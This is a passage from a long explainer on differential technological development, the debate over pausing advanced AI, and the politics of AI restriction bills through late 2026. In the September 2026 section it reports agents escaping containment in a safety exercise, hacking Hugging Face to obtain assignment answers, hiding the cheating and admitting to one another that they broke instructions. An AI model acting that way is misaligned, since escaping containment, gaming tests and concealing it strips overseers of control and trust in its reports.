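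Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, had made a more sweeping objection to Joy. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad for society, even after living with them for decades, and asked how anyone could then decide in advance which inventions to give up.

This objection is weaker than it seems when applied to defences. We can tell that seat belts make cars safer without deciding whether cars are good overall. Nielsen agrees that it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, and gives fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as examples. The objection is much stronger against holding back a technology that nobody has built yet, because a mistake could deprive people of an invention as useful as the car. This is a good reason to want more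 evidence before slowing a technology than before funding a defence.

Nielsen doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He recommends that several independent groups assess whether a technology reduces risk, and that they repeat the assessment as circumstances change. He also wants historians to find out which past technologies had surprising effects. Funders are already paying for work they assume is protective, so mistakes could make the world more dangerous.

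### How the idea has been received

Advocates of progress have generally liked the half of the idea that involves building things. Kurzweil wanted to develop "immune" responses to new dangers, and Buterin describes himself as a techno-optimist. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis suggests a practical reason to emphasise this half. People generally like new technology and access to knowledge, so trying to shut research down will probably meet more resistance than funding protective work. The post adds that bans on research seem to have a patchy record. It also says that protective research may have useful side effects, while slowing a technology may have harmful ones. It makes these points tentatively and without much evidence.

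Supporters of progress have been more hostile when the idea comes with strong controls. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom argued that some future invention might devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing misuse, and he considered very extensive surveillance as one way to prevent it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Progress Forum, called this argument "a wet blanket thrown over Enlightenment values". The critic explains that part of the case for political liberty is that free societies produce more technology, so if technology is very dangerous, liberty starts to look dangerous too. The fear is reasonable, given what Bostrom was willing to consider, but it applies much less to air filters and vaccines, which protect people without surveillance.

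Nielsen thinks both sides can be naive. Some accelerationists treat safety as the enemy, and some safety campaigners see no benefit in going faster. He points out that markets are good at making products safer when the customer bears an obvious risk. Three de Havilland Comets, among the first jet airliners, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. An engineered disease fits that description, which is a reason to expect too little investment in defences unless governments or donors pay.

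People who are sceptical of technology in general object instead that differential technological development assumes, as Nielsen puts it, that "the cure for technology is more technology". He considers this an underexamined weakness. Even when new technology helps attack and defence equally, it gives more power to the people who understand and control it. He thinks supporters of differential development are very similar in this respect to people who want almost no limits on technology.

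According to Convergence Analysis, the writer Brian Tomasik goes further and suspects, with caveats, that technology as a whole tends to increase risk, and he has tentatively suggested advancing the social sciences and a more cosmopolitan outlook faster than technology. Bostrom's original idea doesn't cover this, because it only compares one technology with another. Others have since broadened it to "differential progress", which also covers changes in knowledge, politics and values. The broader version may appeal more to people who distrust engineers, but it makes classification harder. It is hard to predict whether a missile shield will make war less likely, and at least as hard to predict the effects of a change in people's values.

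## The argument over making an exception for advanced AI

Differential technological development leaves people to decide which technologies are dangerous. Many campaigners for a pause in AI say they favour technology and economic growth, but want a single exception for superintelligence, or for AI that could do nearly every mental task as well as a person (artificial general intelligence, or AGI).

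### The premises

The argument for making an exception usually depends on three premises. Very advanced AI could do extreme, irreversible harm, such as killing everyone. The harm would fall on billions of people who never agreed to the risk. And if the world delayed building it, people would use the extra time to make it safer. Someone who believes all this can consistently support nuclear reactors, vaccines and rockets, which do not put everyone at risk.

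In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that for people who think AGI is highly likely to destroy the world, opposing it is "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste". Germans could buy radioactive toothpaste in the 1940s, and its disappearance did not harm dentistry. She thought the best visions of the future would include excellent technologies and leave out terrible ones.

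The comparison with radioactive toothpaste works only for people who already think an AI disaster is likely. People lost nothing by giving up radioactive toothpaste, because ordinary toothpaste cleaned teeth just as well. AI could bring enormous benefits, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent faces a choice more like whether to take a powerful drug with a rare but fatal side effect. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is alarming but doesn't make the benefits irrelevant.

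Elmore and De Simone, writing as leaders of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that a pause is itself part of progress. They gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air. The aircraft was new and complicated, but people want an aircraft to be safe above all. During a pause, companies would not release more powerful models, but research and public debate would continue. Elmore and De Simone accused accelerationists of treating all technologies alike, whatever their effects, and of judging future technologies by past ones that turned out well.

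They are right that past successes cannot show that a particular new technology is safe, but the aircraft is a less helpful example. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing, so it was clear how to fix it. Nobody can yet say what would make superintelligence safe, so it is much harder to say when a pause should end.

Barnett, who wants AI to advance faster, disputes the first two premises. In 2024, in his series of posts *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he debated irreversibility with a commenter, Emre Kaplan, who thought that making a utopia 2 per cent more likely mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett answered that large changes are generally hard to reverse, and that a habit of delaying them would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another commenter replied that caution might have been the right attitude even then, since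 people know only in hindsight that industry turned out well. Human extinction would also differ from industrialization because it would leave nobody to correct mistakes. People could not bring back the world before factories, but they could still correct mistakes, as they did with laws on working hours and clean air.

On consent, a critic asked who gave AI companies "the right to risk the lives of 8 billion people". Barnett replied that he judges actions by their consequences and sees little moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. He has relatives who might live if AI speeds up medicine and will probably die if AGI is many years late. Most people have relatives like that, and nobody has asked them to consent to a delay either. The lack of consent is a good reason for the public to have a say, but it doesn't settle what the public should choose. The Statement on Superintelligence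 of October 2025, which EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* quotes, calls for a prohibition that would last until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", but it sets no such condition for imposing the prohibition.

### What people would do with the time

Grace thought that even a short delay could be valuable. A one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of them well. Relations between countries can also improve, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread.

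In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) called the idea that slower development would be more careful "frankly very silly". He thought American institutions were getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would leave the decision to less competent people. He also expected that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for the military instead of stopping it. He thought only Yudkowsky's plan, to hold off until scientists find ways to make people more intelligent, gave a reason for waiting.

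Landau-Taylor blames the campaigners for much of the progress they fear. Warnings about superintelligence helped inspire the founders of OpenAI, and donors worried about AI were early investors in its rival DeepMind. He compares this to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear reactors led to more coal plants. The history is embarrassing for the campaigners, but it mostly shows the danger of telling ambitious people that a technology will be powerful, and everyone now knows that about AI. His point about institutions is a better reason to doubt that delay would help, though technical research can accumulate even under a bad government.

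A delay could also slow safety research, just as it can slow work on other defences. Grace acknowledged that if safety research goes better with more advanced systems to study, and only a limited delay is possible, it might be wiser to wait and use that delay when AI is closer to being dangerous. She knew of no analysis that settled the question.

A pause may also achieve little if a rival keeps building. Grace used a simple game to show when racing makes sense. Two players each own property worth ten units, and building AI costs one unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes the other's property. But if either builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. When that chance is 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other.

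Under her payoffs, a player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p* units, where *p* is the chance of disaster, against zero if neither builds. Building alone is therefore better only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player is already building, joining in gives −1 − 10*p* and holding back gives −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, both players would keep an agreement to stop if they trusted each other, but either would build if they expected the other to.

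The numbers are invented, and Grace points out that extinction would be much worse than losing ten units. If it counts as a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent, but the upper one stays at 90. A worse disaster therefore gives both sides more reason to agree to stop, but it gives no more reason to a player who is sure the other will carry on, at least in this game, where a second builder adds no danger. In reality, a race would probably make both sides less careful.

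### If AI supplies most economic growth

The strongest objection to the exception is Barnett's argument in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that AI will eventually supply nearly all growth. Because this argument is about cost, it helps to put numbers on it.

Suppose that incomes would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and that a pause removes AI's whole contribution. The table's figures are invented, though the last row matches the tenfold rise in growth that Barnett expects.

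| AI's share of growth | Yearly growth with AI | Yearly growth under a pause | Rise in income over ten years with AI | Rise over a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 2% | 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 48% | 22% |
| 90% | 20% | 2% | 519% | 22% |

The pause costs very little at a 10 per cent share, but at 90 per cent people give up a sixfold increase in income, which would be an extraordinary sacrifice. Even then, growth would continue at 2 per cent, as it would have if nobody had invented AI, so "halting technology itself" is an exaggeration on these assumptions.

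The charge that pausing AI is anti-progress would be closer to the truth if AI replaced other sources of growth instead of adding to them. For example, universities might stop training researchers whose work AI can do. Suppose total growth stayed at 2 per cent while AI's share of it rose. A pause would leave growth of 1.8 per cent if AI supplied a tenth, 1 per cent if it supplied half and 0.2 per cent if it supplied nine-tenths. A pause would then reduce growth more the longer people had relied on AI, which is a reason to pause early if at all.

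Barnett's comparison with electricity in 1880 is about future growth, since electricity contributed almost nothing to the economy then. A pause in 1880 would have taken little away from anyone at the time, but it would have delayed the motors, lighting and factories of the next fifty years. Advocates of a pause therefore cannot answer him just by pointing out that AI accounts for little of today's growth.

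#### Existing systems and robots

A pause on training more powerful models would leave current ones in use. In the comments on Barnett's post, one reader predicted that if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year as companies adapted AI to robots and other uses. Even with a pause by 2027, this reader expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, and saw the remaining problems as fairly ordinary engineering ones, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce.

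Barnett was "pretty confident" that robots would not replace a tenth of current manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. He added that most pause advocates propose limiting the supply of graphics processing units, the chips AI companies use, which developers also need to train robots. Robotics is limited more by data than by chips, but developers produce much of the data by running simulations on the same chips. A limit would therefore slow robots too, though less than it would slow language models.

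If the reader is right about 5 per cent and Barnett is right that growth would otherwise reach 20 per cent, a pause would reduce growth by three-quarters instead of nine-tenths, which is still a large loss. Barnett's point about chips also shows that the size of the loss depends on how governments enforce the pause. A general shortage of chips would affect robot makers, but a rule against training larger models would not.

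The value of existing systems also depends on how quickly people adopt them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that new AI methods, the products built on them and their adoption move at different speeds, and that the large economic effects will take decades. On that view, existing systems would keep producing gains for years during a pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees and predicts that advanced AI will spread quickly. If it does, people would soon use up the gains from existing systems. Either way, a fixed set of tools cannot raise growth forever, so a long pause would eventually sacrifice more growth per year than a short one.

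Grace suggested that developers could also keep building narrow systems for purposes such as medical research. She thought these might do a lot to extend people's lives even without AGI, but noted that others disagreed. Narrow systems could save many patients without producing Barnett's tenfold increase in growth, which depends on AI being able to replace human workers and researchers in general.

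#### A delay and a ban

In the last row of the table, incomes reach about 6.2 times their starting level after ten years. Starting with a two-year pause, during which growth is 2 per cent, delays reaching that level by about 1.8 years. Under a permanent ban, incomes take about 92 years to reach it. The difference is so large that an argument against a ban has little bearing on a short pause.

But it isn't always clear which one campaigners want. Grace thought any delay would probably be temporary, and found it hard to understand the fear that research would never restart. Elmore, in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, thought it very unlikely that humanity would never build AGI, unless another catastrophe set civilisation back. Yet the conditions she and De Simone set for resuming work on superintelligence are much more demanding than this suggests. They want trustworthy institutions, plans for job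 losses, a culture in which people think more deeply about the future, and broad consensus, perhaps through a global referendum. They also want people to compare the likely outcomes of resuming with those of an indefinite pause.

A pause that lasts until a culture has become thoughtful enough could easily become permanent, even if nobody intended it, because there is no obvious way to tell when that has happened, as there is with the result of a referendum. Barnett has argued that enforcing an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. That is speculative, but it is a fair objection to a pause with no workable end.

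#### Growth and danger

A technology's share of growth does not show how dangerous it is. AI could supply 90 per cent of growth and still have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. However, in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, Cotra, who studies AI risk, observes that people who expect AI to speed up science enormously also tend to worry most about it. Some expect the world of 2050 to be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. A campaigner who believes this cannot also say that a long pause would mean giving up little.

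Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his case mainly on the benefits to people alive today, especially from better medicine. These benefits can be compared with the risk of extinction by counting lives. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would save more people alive today than would die because of it, provided it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AGI prevented fewer deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough.

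This calculation leaves out income, future generations and the number of years each person might gain. But it shows that Barnett and the campaigners most need to agree on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Barnett would not cure ageing if doing so made extinction 40 percentage points more likely. He favours speed because he thinks the danger is fairly small and doubts that delay would reduce it by much.

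### Technologies that ended earlier worlds

Barnett's other argument does not depend on AI contributing to growth. Campaigners say AI is the first technology, except perhaps nuclear weapons, to threaten the whole human species. Barnett replies that technology has ended people's worlds before. The spread of farming brought war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, and many hunter-gatherer cultures disappeared. He says the people in those cultures lost everything that mattered to them, but from a wider point of view the world continued. He thinks it would continue after AI too, because most of the valuable lives in the future will be those of digital people.

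This argument requires much stronger moral assumptions than the one about growth. It assumes that AI systems have experiences or interests that matter, and that their lives would make up for the loss of ours. A reader can want faster growth and reject both assumptions. Barnett expects people and AI to live together peacefully and says human extinction would be very bad, but he denies that it would destroy everything of value.

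Commenters on an earlier version of the post attacked the comparison with farming. One said that people took up farming to feed themselves and their children, and might have refused if they had known it would lead to invasion. Barnett agreed that people today understand their choice better, but thought farming had still been good overall. Another commenter pointed out that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, and that farmers outnumbered them and then killed or displaced them. Barnett answered that most people are not choosing AI either, since only a few are building it.

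His answer makes the comparison more accurate but also supports the campaigners' complaint about consent. If farming was a disaster for the hunter-gatherers, they had good reason to resist it, however much their conquerors' descendants later benefited. AI would not be the first technology to destroy a way of life, but it doesn't follow that the people who stand to lose theirs should accept it.

Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI is roughly a normal science like physics or biology, though perhaps more dangerous, and that people should manage its risks in similar ways rather than treat it as an exception. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban all AI because they think doom is certain. But biologists have agreed not to build mirror bacteria while the rest of biology continues, so treating AI like biology could still mean stopping one kind of work.

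### Where the line could go

Making an exception for advanced AI would require a rule that separates the dangerous kind of AI from the rest. The obvious criteria are how much computation developers use to train a system, how general it is, how much it acts on its own, and whether it helps to build better AI. This table shows which common uses of AI in late 2026 each criterion would restrict on its own.

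| | Computation | Generality | Autonomy | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot answering questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same model working as a coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when it works on AI |
| Small downloadable model run as an agent | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Only when it works on AI |
| Program that predicts protein shapes | Probably not | No | No | No |
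| Driverless car | Probably not | No | Yes | No |

Computation is the easiest to measure. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) multiplied by the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers know this number before training starts, so a regulator can stop them in time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses special risks if its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but it imposes extra duties on such models, not a ban.

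The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, after two years they would need only a ninth. A fixed limit would therefore miss more and more dangerous systems, and lowering it to catch them would restrict more and more harmless ones. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

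A moratorium on new data centres is a much cruder version of the same rule, because it would limit computation for everyone, including hospitals that want to run existing models. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht wrote that its advocates "are Luddites, of course", and predicted that it would crash the AI market. The insult is too sweeping, since some advocates want to stop only the most advanced systems. But data centres can run harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so a moratorium would restrict much more than those advocates intend.

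Generality is closer to what campaigners fear, and a rule based on it would spare most medical and scientific programs. But generality alone no longer works as a warning sign, because every popular chatbot is already general. Such a rule could also be too narrow, since it would allow a program that only designed viruses.

A limit on autonomy would have to cover how people use a model as well as how developers train it. A chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it keep working without asking permission. Anyone with a downloadable model can do this at home. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a strict limit would shut down a large and useful industry.

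The narrowest restriction would cover only AI self-improvement. The fear is that AI will build better AI, which will do the same again, faster than people can check the results. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited this danger in arguing that it should be possible to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. A rule against self-improvement would not affect doctors, robot makers or ordinary programmers. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and much of that work is routine. An inspector would need access to the companies' private work to decide when fixing a bug in training software becomes AI research.

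Some campaigners combine these tests to stop only systems that are general, autonomous and more capable than people. That rule would spare nearly everything in use now and fits their stated reason well. But a developer may not know how capable a system will be until after training it. Current models outdo most specialists at some kinds of mathematics but are worse than ordinary workers at many other jobs, so it isn't obvious what "more capable than people" means for a single system. A law would probably have to use computation as a first test and then measure what the finished model can do. This would delay some harmless systems, but that is a much smaller loss than stopping AI in general.

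### A worry among supporters of slowing down

Some people inside the AI safety community worry that advocates of a slowdown forget how much good technology has done. One of them praised Grace's essay in a later review and thought it had probably changed many people's strategies. But the reviewer also thought technology had been the main force behind humanity's success, and that this should create a very strong presumption against stopping almost any of it. The risk of extinction might overcome that presumption, but the reviewer complained that the arguments winning the most support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and effects on romantic relationships. Anyone who thinks these are enough to stop AI would have to oppose a great deal of other technology too.

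Grace wrote that people who appreciate what technology has done for them can find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". Elmore and De Simone say that technological progress has done incalculable good, but their conditions for ending a pause include plans for job losses and limits on the power of companies. Both concerns would have applied to the power loom. They are reasonable concerns for governments to address, but they don't explain why AI should be the only exception.

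The broader arguments are useful to campaigners because they bring in allies who don't fear extinction. According to Landau-Taylor, some people worried about extinction denounce these groups as Luddites, while others favour alliances of convenience. The reviewer thought such alliances were probably worthwhile, but found it hard to be in one without confusing one's own beliefs with the allies'.

Grace was also relaxed about badly aimed rules. She argued that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it, because obstructing something is easier than making it work well, and she tentatively expected even clumsy efforts to slow the dangerous part. She may be right, but clumsy rules could also slow other technology, which should concern people who want an exception only for advanced AI.

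## How campaigns to restrict AI have been received, 2023 to 2026

The campaign to restrict AI first drew wide attention on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

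The signers stated that they did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", and they hoped people would enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems they already had. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused. Musk launched his own AI company a few months later, which made it easy to suspect that he had wanted time to catch up.

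Andreessen's manifesto followed in October 2023. He described its enemies as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and listed existential risk, "trust and safety", "risk management" and "de-growth" among them. The list therefore grouped people who wanted to pause one kind of AI model with people who wanted to shrink the whole economy. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a line Molnar (2026) quotes in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*. By that reasoning, even a carefully targeted restriction on AI would cost lives.

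### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In its next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, FLI changed its target and sought to prohibit only superintelligence, which the organisers described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. They opened the statement by saying that "innovative AI tools" might bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, just a demand for adequate safety measures.

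The signers differed widely in their politics. They included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The statement was only one sentence long, which probably made it easier for people with very different reasons to sign, but it left future lawmakers to define superintelligence.

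Three weeks later, Scher (2025) tried to fill in the details with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The drafters believed it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

### From data centres to mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought some campaigners had brought hostility on themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. He did not name anyone, but Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre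 to enforce an international ban. Tone can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pause letter was fairly sober and Andreessen's list of enemies included people who do ordinary safety work inside technology companies.

The first bill of 2026 to attempt a halt had a much cruder target, the construction of new data centres. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill of 25 March that would stop this construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill went to the commerce committee the same day.

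In June, Amodei asked for something closer to ordinary regulation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He said stricter rules might be necessary later.

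### September 2026

The argument became much more urgent that summer, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

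On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that had 173 million views within weeks. A few days later, Amodei proposed a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

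FLI held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Bannon both attended, according to *'AI 감속론'에 美 좌·우 진영 한목소리* (정, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report. The reporter attributed their attendance to a shared fear that people would lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. Axios noted that the two men had already joined in opposing data centres. Their alliance makes it harder to dismiss the campaign as one party's project, though data centres are a much broader target than superintelligence.

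### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced a bill on 3 September, and he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas published its details on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described progressives as drawing a line at "one type of AI". Some employees of the leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, whose view that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" does not suggest a dislike of technology.

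*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill with a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

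The pause would stop the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department wrote rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers could then deploy advanced systems with federal approval, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing the illegal part. Individuals who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

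In outline, the sponsors want to outlaw superintelligence, license the most advanced AI below it, and leave other software alone. But their first definition is much wider than FLI's. A system that did many kinds of office work as well as an ordinary person could arguably "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks without coming close to outperforming everyone at nearly everything.

In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen points out that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and one concerning hacking. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of them. In their press release, the sponsors complained that today's models "can automate research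 to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. He also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

This is a strong objection. The sponsors could reply that they meant to stop what the leading companies are doing now, since the bill pauses that work anyway. But the pause would end once there were rules, while a model with a precursor trait would stay illegal unless its makers could remove the trait. The ability to speed up AI research may be impossible to separate from the ability to write good software. And because the bill forbids possession, it could affect customers who use a model for something else.

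Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on far weaker rules. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quoted Sanders urging candidates to "start talking about it now". Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that their leaders had joined the calls for legislation. The party takes over in January but will still have to deal with President Trump, who has dismissed such calls.

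### The backlash

Trump wrote in September that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) collected these remarks and more than 10,000 posts from X. He used keyword searches and AI tools to find dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack.

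Some critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Each of these criticisms became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

The liability argument is about policy, but most of the others are about campaigners' motives. In 2023, Andreessen argued that slower technological progress would leave people poorer and sicker. Many of the posts in 2026 instead accused campaigners of belonging to a sect, a party or a paid influence operation. Campaigners can't answer these accusations by listing the technologies they support.

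According to Johnston, much of the activity came from accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry, and political groups that work for the industry. He names Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, both advocacy groups with industry ties, and Alliance for the Future, which does not disclose its donors. He also names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, co-hosted by Friedberg, the investor who called fears about jobs Luddite.

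Johnston is sympathetic to the people under attack. He searched for accounts that were already promoting the backlash, so he cannot show what proportion of all sceptics have industry ties. A surge in posts after a famous resignation could come from coordination or many people reacting to the same news. He acknowledges that several of the busiest critics had no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left who think companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products.

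Critics mainly accuse the safety movement of being rich and organised, and they are right about the money. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI. FLI received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Buterin in 2021, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. On the other side, Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ng's complaint about message-testing would apply equally to any well-run political group, including those that oppose regulation.

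Funding helps explain why the public hears certain arguments so often, but it is a poor guide to which side is right because both sides are well funded.

Some critics made no such accusations. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on a conservative site, recommended regulation and better security instead of a ban. A supporter of a narrower law could share Schlangen's complaint about the wording of the Sanders bill. The administration's record was also mixed. Amodei later thanked the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that its Accord on Super Intelligence called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies.

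### Allies and extremists

Critics can find some evidence among the campaign's potential allies that it is hostile to AI in general. In May 2026 a group of researchers and journalists launched the AI Resist List, a database of resistance to the AI industry around the world. Molnar, who helped build it, describes lawsuits against data centres, an artist's program that makes chatbots absurdly slow, and a website that mocks Microsoft's AI features as "Microslop". In Quilicura, a working-class district on the edge of Santiago, residents spent twelve hours answering 25,000 questions by hand to make people think about what they give up when they ask a machine.

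But many of the list's entries are selective. A Japanese union wanted IBM to disclose the data its AI used to help set wages. More than 1,000 Amazon employees demanded "no AI with dirty energy", a say for workers, and no AI for violence, surveillance or deportation. These people object to particular uses and owners, as Merchant does, and are hardly concerned with superintelligence. If they march with FLI's supporters against a data centre, an onlooker may reasonably conclude that the march is against AI in general.

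Violence is a more serious problem for campaigners. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat it linked to a former associate of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said the man had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. The group had little choice but to respond, though it did so before anyone at OpenAI was hurt.

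People disagree about who encourages anti-tech extremism. When campaigners warn that a company may kill everyone, critics may ask whether the warning will drive somebody to attack it. But Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that experts also blame the technology's promoters, because talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. On this view, peaceful campaigns for a law could reduce the danger by giving frightened people something else to do.

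Campaigners have been more careful to distance themselves from violence than from broader opposition to AI. FLI wrote exemptions into both of its appeals, but it gave a platform to politicians who oppose data centres in general. Turning away everyone with broader objections would have made it much harder to bring Sanders and Bannon together.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei has worked harder than most to avoid the anti-progress charge. He began his September essay with the diseases he expects AI to cure, and wrote that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He said that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology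 by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of the most advanced development. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks people can build it safely.

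The proposed speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use its newest model for research on making AI more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to set this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will voluntarily start with 14 days, and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect these measures to cost it much.

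Conservatives were unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei had "once again" asked the government to impose his own rules on all the leading companies, and that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The claim about their reception is too strong, given how Altman and Musk had received the September essay. But suspicion of self-interest also came from the left. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but pointed out that his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf also objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

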